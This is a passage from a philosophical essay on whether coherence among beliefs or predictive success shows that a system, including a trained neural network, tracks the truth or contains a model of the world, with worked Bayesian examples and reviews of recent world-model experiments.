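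That deals well with invention, but less well with a steady fault in the input. A system that gets all its "observations" from the ERA5 weather record could stay coherent and stable indefinitely while sharing that record's excess of drizzle. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, also suspects that BonJour's argument depends entirely on the Observation Requirement rather than on coherence. Most influential coherentists give a special role to beliefs close to experience. Depending on how they describe that role, they may be weak foundationalists, who think some beliefs have a little support of their own that coherence can increase. BonJour later became a foundationalist.

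### Witnesses who agree

The philosopher C. I. Lewis (not the Lewis who replied to Putnam) was a weak foundationalist of this kind. In 1946, he described unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. One such witness's report might barely raise the probability of the story. But a false witness could have told any of a vast number of stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence for several false witnesses to tell the same one. C. I. Lewis compared this to drawing the only white marble from a very large lot every time. He thought the same reasoning applies to memories and the senses. A faint memory from the age of five is poor evidence, but many such memories that fit together can make an event highly probable.

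For a version with numbers, take a crime with ten equally likely suspects, including Smith. The probability that Smith is guilty starts at 0.1, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose each witness names Smith 60 percent of the time if he is guilty and 30 percent of the time if he is innocent. Each independent report then doubles the odds, so after $n$ reports

$$P(\text{guilty}\mid n\text{ reports})=\frac{0.1\times 2^n}{0.1\times 2^n+0.9}.$$

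| Reports naming Smith | Independent, twice as likely if he is guilty | Independent, equally likely either way | Later reports copied from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

"Independent" here means conditionally independent. Write $A$ for "Smith is guilty" and $E_1$ and $E_2$ for the two witnesses' reports that he is. Once we fix whether $A$ is true, one report makes no difference to the chance of the other:

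$$P(E_2\mid E_1,A)=P(E_2\mid A),\qquad P(E_2\mid E_1,\neg A)=P(E_2\mid\neg A).$$

The reports can still be correlated, but only through the fact they are about. Before anyone speaks, there is a 33 percent chance that the second witness will name Smith. After the first witness names him, the chance rises to about 35 percent, because Smith now looks a little more likely to be guilty.

If the second witness just repeats whatever the first one said, the second report would be the same whether or not Smith did it, so it adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.18. A second witness who copies half the time and otherwise reports independently raises the probability to 0.21, compared with 0.31 for a fully independent one. C. I. Lewis saw that if agreement counted as evidence even without independence, liars could make a claim more probable just by coordinating their stories.

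Sources can influence each other's reports without conspiring. Bovens and Hartmann imagine three sources in a murder case. One says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and another that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together. But if all three sources saw only the jacket, and two of them reported what they inferred from it, the fit is no evidence that the story is true. A single language model's answers could be linked in a similar way because they all depend on the same parameters and training data, and this is a reason to be cautious about agreement among them.

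### Agreement cannot create credibility

C. I. Lewis held that each report must have some credibility of its own before agreement between reports can make them more credible. BonJour disagreed, arguing that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will eventually leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if the reports have no initial credibility. In 1997, Michael Huemer published an argument against BonJour's claim that covered witnesses who all say the same thing. Olsson extended it to reports with different contents.

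The proof is short. Assume that all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, that the reports are conditionally independent, and that each is worthless when taken singly:

$$P(A\mid E_1)=P(A),\qquad P(A\mid E_2)=P(A).$$

1. By Bayes's theorem, $P(A\mid E_1)=P(E_1\mid A)\,P(A)/P(E_1)$. Since this equals $P(A)$, it follows that $P(E_1\mid A)=P(E_1)$. A report that is no more likely than average when $A$ is true must also be no less likely than average when $A$ is false, so $P(E_1\mid\neg A)=P(E_1)$. The same goes for $E_2$.
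2. By conditional independence, the probability of getting both reports is $P(E_1)P(E_2)$ if $A$ is true, and also $P(E_1)P(E_2)$ if $A$ is false. So it is $P(E_1)P(E_2)$ overall.
3. Applying Bayes's theorem to the pair gives

$$P(A\mid E_1,E_2)=\frac{P(E_1)P(E_2)\,P(A)}{P(E_1)P(E_2)}=P(A).$$

Each further report of this kind multiplies the top and bottom by the same number, so even twenty witnesses would leave the probability of Smith's guilt at 0.1.

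Olsson's extension matters because people's beliefs rarely just repeat one another. In his example, Helen says that Robert has a gun and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. Each claim makes the other more likely. But if the reports are independent and neither on its own is evidence for what it says, together they do not change the probability that both claims are true.

Many people will find this hard to accept, because if twenty strangers all pick Smith out of ten suspects, it seems he must be guilty. Roche discusses the explanation that we tend to imagine witnesses who are as likely to be truth-tellers as liars. Such witnesses are far from worthless. Suppose a liar picks one of the nine wrong names at random. If Smith is guilty, such a witness names him half the time. If he is innocent, only a liar would name him, and would do so one time in nine, so the chance is one in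 eighteen. The report is therefore nine times as likely if Smith is guilty. One such report raises the probability of his guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, and two raise it to 0.9. To be worthless, a witness would have to be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

Roche uses this to defend BonJour. BonJour may have meant that a report has no credibility if it leaves its claim no more than 50 percent likely. He would then be right, and C. I. Lewis could be too. In the table above, one report leaves Smith probably innocent, but seven make his guilt 93 percent likely.

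Roche also argues that coherentists never needed to deny that single beliefs can be statistically linked to the truth. He adapts BonJour's case of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who believes that the president is in New York but has no reason to trust his own clairvoyance. A coherentist would call Norman's belief unjustified but agree that it raises the probability that the president is in New York. This is a fair defence of coherentism as a theory of justification, but someone who wants to know whether a learning system is right cares about the statistical link, and Olsson's proof shows that coherence can't create that link when the single beliefs have none.

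### Davidson's interpreter

The initial credibility therefore needs a source. C. I. Lewis argued that we could make no sense of facts about the past unless we gave our memories some initial trust. Donald Davidson (1986) had a more ambitious answer. He complained that foundationalists had never explained how an experience could justify a belief, and he looked to the nature of belief itself for a reason to trust beliefs.

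Davidson imagines someone trying to understand a speaker whose language nobody has translated. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts and what is happening at the time. But acceptance depends both on what a sentence means and on what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. If the speaker accepts a certain sentence whenever it rains, the interpreter could translate it as "it is raining" and credit the speaker with a true belief, or translate it as "it is dry" and conclude that the speaker is wrong every time. Davidson thinks the interpreter can't begin without assuming that, in the simplest cases, people's beliefs are true and are about whatever regularly causes them. He also thinks a fully informed interpreter could use this method to work out everything a speaker means and believes. It follows that anything with beliefs has mostly true ones, so there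 is some presumption in favour of each belief, and a stronger one if it coheres with the rest.

The appeal to causes is essential because, as Putnam's examples showed, it is easy to find an interpretation that makes a system's beliefs true if nothing else constrains the choice of interpretation.

This argument shows only that the speaker will be mostly right by the interpreter's standards, and the two of them might share their mistakes. To rule that out, Davidson imagined an omniscient interpreter, who knows everything about the world and what causes the speaker to accept each sentence, but still has to work out the speaker's beliefs in the usual way. This interpreter would also find the speaker mostly right, and would be judging by correct standards.

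One problem is that the omniscient interpreter is only possible, while Davidson needs a conclusion about the beliefs people actually have. Even if every speaker is mostly right in any world that contains such an interpreter, our world may not contain one, and people in it may not be mostly right. Davidson could reply that the interpreter only illustrates what fixes the content of beliefs, and that the same facts fix it whether or not anyone is there to interpret. But then the argument depends entirely on his claim about what fixes content, and the interpreter gives a sceptic who rejects that claim no reason to accept the conclusion.

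Another problem is that interpreters can make beliefs come out true by changing what they take the beliefs to be about. If an interpreter traces the outputs of a weather model to ERA5, the most charitable reading may be that the model has largely true beliefs about ERA5, including its drizzle. That reading is of little use to people who wanted to know about rain. A guarantee that most beliefs are true also doesn't identify the true ones. A system could be right about thousands of trivial matters and wrong about the one that somebody asked about. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion has the same limit, since it requires only that verdicts be mostly right.

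### Two impossibility theorems

Suppose we grant everything that C. I. Lewis asked for, so that the reports are independent and each has some credibility. It still doesn't follow that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true. To investigate this, philosophers needed a way of measuring coherence. Two simple measures for a pair of claims are

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A\text{ or }B)},\qquad \text{Shogenji's measure}=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}.$$

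With ten equally likely suspects, two reports that "Smith did it" have an overlap of 1 and a Shogenji score of 10. Two reports that "Smith, Jones or Brown did it" also have an overlap of 1, but their Shogenji score is 3.3, because agreement on something vague is less striking. If one witness says "Smith or Jones" and another says "Smith or Brown", the overlap is 0.33 and the Shogenji score is 2.5.

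Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence could not track truth on any measure. They described a detective who has good evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but also has a credible witness who saw him two hundred miles away. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin. This makes the detective's beliefs more coherent but less likely to all be true, since each added claim could be false. Olsson explains that Klein and Warfield mistakenly compared the probabilities of bare claims, when they should have compared the probabilities given that someone has reported or come to believe them. A longer list comes with more reports, which can raise its probability. In the extreme case where three claims are almost certain to be true or false together, the witness table applies, and the probability is about 0.31 with two reports and about 0.47 with three.

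Bovens and Hartmann found a more serious difficulty, which they first published in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, give a version with simple numbers. They compare two sets of three claims. All the witnesses are independent and equally reliable, and the two sets are equally likely to be wholly true before anyone reports. Let $x$ be the chance of a report if its claim is false, divided by its chance if the claim is true. Bovens and Hartmann define reliability as $1-x$. If $a_i$ is the initial probability that exactly $i$ of the claims are false, then

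$$P(\text{all true}\mid\text{reports})=\frac{a_0}{a_0+a_1x+a_2x^2+a_3x^3},$$

because each false claim makes the full set of reports less likely by a factor of $x$.

| | Set S | Set T |
|---|---|---|
| Initial chance that no claim is false | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one is false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two are false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three are false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Chance that all are true after the reports, reliability 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
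| Chance that all are true after the reports, reliability 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

When witnesses are highly reliable, two false reports at once are very unlikely, so the main risk is a single false claim, which is less likely with set T. With less reliable witnesses, two false reports become a real possibility, and this counts heavily against set T. The order of the sets switches at a reliability of 0.8.

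A standard coherence measure depends only on the probabilities of the claims, so its ranking of S and T can't change with the witnesses' reliability. Ranking S higher is wrong when that reliability is 0.9, and ranking T higher is wrong when it is 0.5. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, objects that a measure could avoid both errors by scoring the two sets as equally coherent. But Bovens and Hartmann use a stricter definition, under which equally coherent sets must also be equally probable, so a tie would fail their test too.

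Olsson's own theorem needs only two witnesses who say the same thing. Each witness is either completely reliable, with probability $r$, or a guesser, who asserts the claim with a probability equal to its initial probability $h$. Nobody knows which kind of witness they are dealing with. After both have asserted the claim, its probability is

$$h^*=\frac{\big(h+r(1-h)\big)^2}{h+r^2(1-h)}.$$

Olsson holds $r$, the probability that the witnesses are reliable, fixed. He lets $h$, the claim's initial probability, vary because he thinks it is too closely connected to coherence to count as a separate factor. As $h$ rises from 0, $h^*$ falls to a minimum at $h=r/(1+r)$ and then rises again. The counterexamples are possible because the location of this minimum depends on $r$.

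For example, suppose there are a hundred equally likely suspects. In one case, both witnesses name Smith, so $h=0.01$. In another, both say only that the culprit is one of thirty dockworkers, so $h=0.3$. If each witness has a 50 percent chance of being reliable, the probability that Smith is guilty is 0.99, and the probability that a dockworker is guilty is 0.89. Two guessers would almost never both pick Smith, so agreement on Smith is strong evidence that the witnesses know something. But if each witness has only a 2 percent chance of being reliable, the probabilities are 0.09 for Smith and 0.33 for the dockworkers. A measure that scores either agreement as more coherent than the other therefore gets one of these comparisons wrong.

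Olsson proves that a similar counterexample exists for every measure that distinguishes between cases of full agreement. The overlap measure escapes this theorem because it gives every case of full agreement a score of 1, but it has a different problem. If two people report that a die landed on one, their reports score 1. If 99 people report this and a hundredth reports that it landed on one or two, the score falls to 0.5, although the hundred reports together are much better evidence.

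### How coherentists reply

Huemer changed his mind about his 1997 argument. In *Weak Bayesian Coherentism* (2007), he argues that coherentists can reject the assumptions behind these theorems, and he defends the same conclusion in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011). He proposes that two reports are independent if the second is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. He also proposes a different test for credibility, by which a report has none of its own if it leaves the claim's probability unchanged once we learn that the other witness did *not* agree. Agreement can still raise the claim's probability under these conditions.

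Suppose that if Smith is guilty, both witnesses name him 40 percent of the time, and if he is innocent, they both do so 10 percent of the time. In either case, each witness has a 20 percent chance of being the only one to name him. If only one witness names him, the probability of his guilt stays at its starting value of 0.1, as Huemer requires, and if both do, it rises to 0.31. But once one witness has named him, the probability is already 0.18 before we know what the other will say. This is an average of 0.31 and 0.1, weighted by how likely the second witness is to agree, so it must be above 0.1. By Olsson's standard, then, Huemer's witnesses do have individual credibility. Huemer can answer that the rise comes entirely from the prospect of agreement. The two sides then agree on the probabilities but differ over what to call credibility.

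*Reconciling Probability Theory and Coherentism* (Duddy, 2013) shows that the results about worthless reports don't apply when witnesses agree on incidental details. Suppose again that there are ten suspects and that each witness is nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, so that one accusation leaves the probability of Smith's guilt at 0.1. Both witnesses now add that the culprit wore green gloves. There are twenty equally likely colours, and liars choose one at random. Two liars would rarely choose the same colour, while two truth-tellers would always agree, so the probability of Smith's guilt rises to 0.69. Each report is worthless on its own as evidence about Smith, but it does provide some evidence about the gloves, raising the probability that they were green from 0.05 to about 0.15. Agreement strengthens that evidence and makes it more likely that both witnesses are telling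 the truth, including about Smith.

A more radical reply is to reject the probabilistic framework. In 2021, Ted Poston argued that BonJour's view is provably false only within probability theory, and that the cognitive scientist Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence avoids the problem. In Thagard's theory, a claim coheres with whatever it explains. People should accept or reject two cohering claims together, and accept only one of two conflicting claims. The best set of beliefs is the one that satisfies the most constraints of this kind.

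For example, rain would explain both the wet streets and the full gauge. A burst pipe would explain only the wet streets, and it competes with rain. If we accept rain, the streets and the gauge and reject the pipe, we satisfy three of the four constraints. But we also satisfy three if we accept the pipe and reject everything else, including the observations. In general, swapping every acceptance and rejection never changes which constraints are satisfied. Thagard avoids the problem with a principle that gives observations some acceptability of their own. This is sensible, but it means that his theory also starts with sources that have some credibility, so it doesn't support the idea that coherence can justify beliefs without such sources.

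Angere (2007), in *The Defeasible Nature of Coherentist Justification*, accepts the impossibility theorems but argues that more coherent beliefs can still tend to be more probable, because the theorems only concern what always happens. In Angere's computer simulations, higher coherence usually came with higher probability under almost all of the established measures of coherence, although some measures did better than others. This helps explain why people rely on coherence in everyday life and in science. How useful coherence is for judging a particular system depends on whether that system's beliefs resemble the simulated cases, and they might not if they share a source of error.

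Coherence may also be better evidence about the sources than about what they report. In Olsson's model, if each witness has a 50 percent chance of being reliable, agreement on Smith raises that chance to 98 percent, while agreement on the dockworkers raises it only to 68 percent. If the chance starts at 2 percent, it rises to about 6 percent with agreement on Smith and just over 2 percent with agreement on the dockworkers. In this model, agreement on a more specific claim is always better evidence of reliability, even when that claim ends up less probable than the vaguer one. But the philosopher Stefan Schubert has proved that no measure of coherence tracks reliability in every case either.

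Incoherence is easier to interpret than coherence. The forecaster whose probabilities for Trump and for someone else added up to 1.2 must have made a mistake, and this was clear before the election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes incoherence as often a good reason to consider revising one's beliefs. But incoherence doesn't show which belief to revise, and removing it doesn't guarantee an improvement. The forecaster could restore coherence by lowering either number, including the one that was closer to the truth.

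The defensible part of coherentism is close to C. I. Lewis's original view. When independent sources each have some credibility, their agreement on a claim makes it more probable than any one of them could. But Lewis was wrong to think that we don't need to know how credible the sources are to begin with. As Olsson points out, the final probability depends on it. If each report is twice as likely when Smith is guilty as when he is innocent, seven reports are enough to raise the probability of his guilt above 90 percent. If each is only 1.1 times as likely, it takes 47 reports, and seven leave the probability at 18 percent. Someone who knows only that the witnesses are better than chance and that all seven agree can't tell which case applies.

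## The view that successful prediction shows a model of the world

A set of beliefs can be coherent without ever having been tested, whereas a forecaster whose predictions keep coming true has passed many tests, as has a robot that reliably reaches its destinations. The obvious explanation is that such a system contains a model of the world. If so, its success would be evidence that its internal states are true of the world, and perhaps also that they are about the world at all.

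People have tried to prove something like this for decades. The "good regulator theorem", which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, is often said to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem proves much less. It shows that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each situation in a fixed way. A controller that always does the same thing would meet that condition. The 2025 paper also proves a theorem of its own, which gives a stronger argument for the view.

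### What the theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues describe an environment as a set of states. At each step the agent chooses an action $a$ in the current state $s$, and the probability $p$ of each possible next state depends only on $s$ and $a$. They define a world model as an approximation of all these probabilities, from which one could simulate the environment under any plan.

They assume that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the probabilities never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it always sees which state it is in. The agent takes in a goal and the history so far, and returns one action without randomising. A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen eventually and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The goal's depth, $n$, is the number of steps in its longest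 sequence.

The agent can be imperfect, but its failure rate, measured against the best possible agent, can't exceed $\delta$. If the best agent would achieve a goal 40 percent of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this one must achieve it at least 36 percent of the time. The same must hold for every goal up to depth $n$. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

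### Reading a model off an agent's choices

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets on the same event. Suppose a lift door opens 70 percent of the time when a robot presses a button, and we want to find this unknown figure from the robot's behaviour. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left and then press the button ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most $r$ times, or it can turn right and then press the button ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than $r$ times.

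With ten presses, the chance of at most six openings is 0.35, and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. The best possible robot therefore turns right when $r$ is 6 and left when $r$ is 7. It switches there only if the door's true probability of opening is between about 0.64 and 0.74, so watching which way it turns lets us estimate that probability to within ten percentage points. A hundred presses would narrow the range to about one point. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome yields the whole model. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

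The theorem limits how far each recovered probability, $\hat p$, can be from the true one:

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the largest possible errors are:

| Maximum failure rate | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have an accurate model, provided that it maintains that rate on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If an event happens 1 percent of the time, the model of an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101 could be off by 1.5 percentage points, so the agent's policy might not reflect the event at all.

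Short-sighted agents are another exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent's choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities if it only pursues outcomes that must occur immediately after its first action. A robot trying to open a door immediately only has to identify which of two buttons is more likely to work. It would press the same one whether the buttons worked 90 and 60 percent of the time or 20 and 10 percent.

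No real agent meets the theorem's conditions for every goal, so Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents that violate them. They built a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth the agents could handle.

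### Randomness, blindness and values

The original proof doesn't cover agents that randomise or that can't see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both. For agents that randomise, the extended proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

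Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. We can ask the robot to choose between a run of openings and a run of failures, instead of asking about every possible count. If it prefers trying for three openings in a row to trying for one failure, but prefers trying for one failure to trying for four openings in a row, the door's probability $p$ of opening must satisfy $p^3\ge 1-p\ge p^4$, so $p$ is between 0.68 and 0.72.

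The extension to agents with limited sight applies even to an agent that sees nothing, and such an agent can still be optimal. Once it has picked a bet, it can act at random until it happens to have pressed the button often enough, and it may achieve its goal without ever finding out. The agent has to know the odds because the goals refer to the real states of the world, and somebody who can see those states decides whether it has succeeded. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

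The theorem therefore assumes goals that already have content. It shows that a competent agent has information about how the states in those goals follow one another, but it can't explain how a goal, or anything inside the agent, came to be about a lift door. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's policy encodes a model, but they make no claim about whether the agent uses that model or what the agent knows.

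Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, instead recover models from the estimates many agents learn of how valuable each action is. Estimates for one goal may not be enough. In a maze where each step multiplies the value of reaching the goal by 0.9, every square three steps from the goal is worth 0.73, so the agent's values can't show which of those squares an action leads to. Suppose a second goal is one step from one of these squares and five steps from another. For that goal, the two squares are worth 0.90 and 0.59, so the values distinguish them.

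In general, one goal with no such ties is enough if actions have predictable results and there are finitely many states. If results are random, Letcher and colleagues' guarantee requires at least as many goals as states, though fewer often sufficed in practice. For example, agents that had learned four goals with a simulated robot arm encoded its motion well enough for Letcher and colleagues to plan using the recovered model. The plans were nearly optimal even for reaching particular speeds, although the agents had trained only to reach positions.

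### Structure as content

On a structural account of content, a state represents whatever it shares structure with. A street map is about a city because the points on the map are arranged in the same way as the city's junctions. If this account is right, the recovered models would help explain what an agent's internal states are about, in addition to showing that the agent has useful information.

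For a system that changes over time, sharing structure means that a step inside the system matches a step outside it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give two conditions for this. Let $f$ be the rule by which the world moves from one state to the next, $h$ the system's way of turning world states into internal ones, and $\hat f$ its internal rule for predicting the next internal state. In simplified form, the conditions are

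$$h\big(f(s,a)\big)=\hat f\big(h(s),a\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad h(s)=h(s')\ \text{ only if }\ s=s'.$$

The first condition requires that observing the world after it changes gives the same internal state as observing it before the change and predicting the result. The second requires that different states of the world give different internal states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model that meets both conditions "faithful". They propose this as an engineering standard, but it is about as close a match as a structural theory of content could require.

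The classic objection comes from Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the external world, meaning we know that some relation with a certain pattern holds among physical things, but not what the relation is. Newman replied that this is hardly knowledge at all, because in any collection with the right number of things, some relation has that structure. According to Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough*, philosophers almost ignored Newman's paper until William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived it in 1985.

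A simple example shows why Newman is right. If the weather in some town always goes from dry to cloudy to wet and back to dry, three numbered pebbles can be given the same structure by defining a relation that holds only from pebble 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to 1. Any three objects can be given that structure in the same way. If sharing some structure were enough for content, the pebbles would represent the weather, and a system with three internal states in a cycle would represent the pebbles and any other three objects. Putnam's permutation argument reshuffles the objects that words refer to, while Newman's invents the relations, but both depend on the freedom to choose an interpretation after the fact.

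Defenders of the structural account reply that the system must use the shared structure. Nothing that happens to the pebbles depends on the relation we listed. In a satellite navigation device, the stored connections between junctions determine the route, and deleting one can change it. This is Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion, which researchers can test by altering a network's internal states.

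Newman's problem also arises in experiments, because a sufficiently flexible probe might find almost any structure in a network's activity by computing that structure itself. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, reports a test of this by Charles Jin, a doctoral student at MIT. Jin trained a language model on simple programs that steer a virtual robot and used a probe to read the robot's position and direction from the model. He then changed the meanings of the programming language's commands to see whether the probe would adapt. It did not, which suggests that the language model, not the probe, was tracking the robot.

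This reply deals with invented relations inside the system, but not with those outside it. Even if a network does use a three-state cycle, Newman's theorem guarantees that any three things in the world stand in some relation with the same pattern. To conclude that the cycle is about the weather and not the kings of France, we need a further reason to prefer the weather, for example that the weather causes the network to change state.

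### Impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used taxi journeys in Manhattan to test how often good predictors have the right structure. They took real pick-up and drop-off points and computed routes between them on a map with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 stretches of street. Without giving them the map, they trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next turn. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random wanderings.

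By the usual tests, the networks had learned the city's street layout. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97 percent of the time. Probes also identified the current junction from the networks' internal activity more than 90 percent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks allowed the same onward routes to a destination after reaching a junction by different routes, as a network with a map should. On a score where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest routes got 0.10 and the one trained on random walks got 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the second network's routes, it contained impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. A few errors in an otherwise correct map would not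 explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The faults had practical effects when the researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with another legal one, as a road closure might. With a 1 percent chance of replacement at each turn, the share of valid journeys from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99 percent to 69 percent. With a 10 percent chance, it fell to 8 percent. The network trained on random wanderings still produced valid journeys 97 percent of the time when half its turns were replaced.

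A simple game shows how a system can predict well with a bad map. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each of which can hold 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Vafa and colleagues prove that a system has recovered the whole structure if it identifies the possible next steps exactly in every situation, but a system can be nearly right about those steps without having recovered most of the structure.

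These results fit the theorem. Richens and colleagues show that an agent without an accurate model must fail at some goals, and the detours are goals of that kind. The network trained on the most varied journeys also had a better map than the others. Levinstein told Communications of the ACM that language models have partial world models, which work alongside shallower rules of thumb. The Manhattan networks seem to combine the two in a similar way.

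### The wrong law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths from ellipses before Isaac Newton explained them with forces. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer would make the same advance. They trained one with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.)

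They then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet, reasoning that a system that had learned Newton's laws should pick this up easily. Its force predictions for our solar system were poor. The researchers also searched for the formula that best fit its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. None was close to Newton's law, in which force depends on both masses and falls with the square of the distance, and three left out distance entirely. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

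The test is harsh in one respect, because the force depends on a planet's mass, which barely affects the planet's own orbit if the planet is light. A network could therefore predict orbits perfectly with little information about the mass. But this doesn't explain why distance was missing, since the network received the positions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a likely reason. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. It learned the geometry only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly represent a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers ordinary numerical coordinates, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

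What the new networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. When a network received only the last two, a probe could read the gravitational force from its activity with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, but the dimensions of the ellipse with only about 0.9. With a hundred positions, the values were about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for the force. The first network had learned something like Newton's approach, and the second something like Kepler's. The Keplerian network made better predictions because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise, so choosing between the two by accuracy would have favored the one that represented the force less well.

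### Same forecasts, different models

Suppose that it rains on 30 percent of days. A gauge shows a high level on 90 percent of rainy days and, because it leaks and collects dew, on 10 percent of dry ones. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge high | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Gauge low | 0.03 | 0.63 |

Two models can imply exactly the numbers in the table while disagreeing about what causes what. The first correctly treats rain as the cause. It gives rain a 30 percent chance and calculates the chance of each gauge reading from that. The second wrongly treats the gauge as the cause. It gives a high reading a 34 percent chance, and puts the chance of rain at 79 percent if the reading is high and 4.5 percent if it is low. Given a high reading, both models forecast a 79 percent chance of rain. Their consistency, accuracy and calibration are identical,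 however many days of data we collect.

If someone pours a bucket of water into the gauge, the first model still gives rain a 30 percent chance, while the second raises it to 79 percent.

Richens and colleagues note that their theorem has the same gap. If a state has two parts and one influences the other within the same moment, an agent that is optimal for every goal need not know which influences which, because almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible with either direction. The agent must know the effects of its own actions, including emptying a bucket into the gauge if it can do that, but it need not know the effects of interventions it cannot make.

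An intervention could also distinguish the Keplerian network from the Newtonian one. If an asteroid knocked a planet onto a new path, a network that works from the last two positions would need only two positions after the impact to predict that path. A network that fits an ellipse to the last hundred positions would still include points from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues conjecture that only Newtonian models can handle situations far outside their training, but they did not test this.

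### Success without the model

The systems in these experiments had no component designed to model the world. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider studied three that have one, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on deliberately simple tasks such as swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. They ran each system's internal model forward through a recorded series of actions and compared the internal state it predicted with the state the system computed from observations of what actually happened.

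A system could compute this score for itself, because the score compares two of the system's own states. But a high score isn't enough to show that the system models the world, because a system that discards most of what it sees may have internal states that are easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also trained probes to predict the simulator's true positions and velocities.

In one version of the pole task, TD-MPC2 and LeWM each received a single camera image and the true velocities. TD-MPC2's predictions thirty steps ahead (less than a second) accounted for only 5 percent of the variation in its internal states. It still earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 it earned when given the complete state of the cart and pole. LeWM's predictions accounted for 94 percent of the variation in its own internal states, but it earned only 195. Swinging the pole up takes longer than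 thirty steps, so a model that is accurate over thirty steps can still be useless for planning the whole movement.

TD-MPC2 succeeded because other parts, which had learned to propose actions and estimate their value, made up for the bad model. When the researchers removed those parts and planned with the internal model alone, the versions that learned from images did much worse on two of the three tasks. So a structure inside a system may be called a "world model" without explaining the system's success. This makes it difficult to identify content by looking for the structure in use.

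In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found no correlation between reward and the accuracy of the internal model, the component built to make predictions. Letcher and colleagues instead recovered models from their agents' values for several goals, and found a rank correlation of 0.98 between how well the agents performed and how accurate those models were. An agent's values can contain accurate information about the world even if its predictive component does not.

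### Do successful systems converge?

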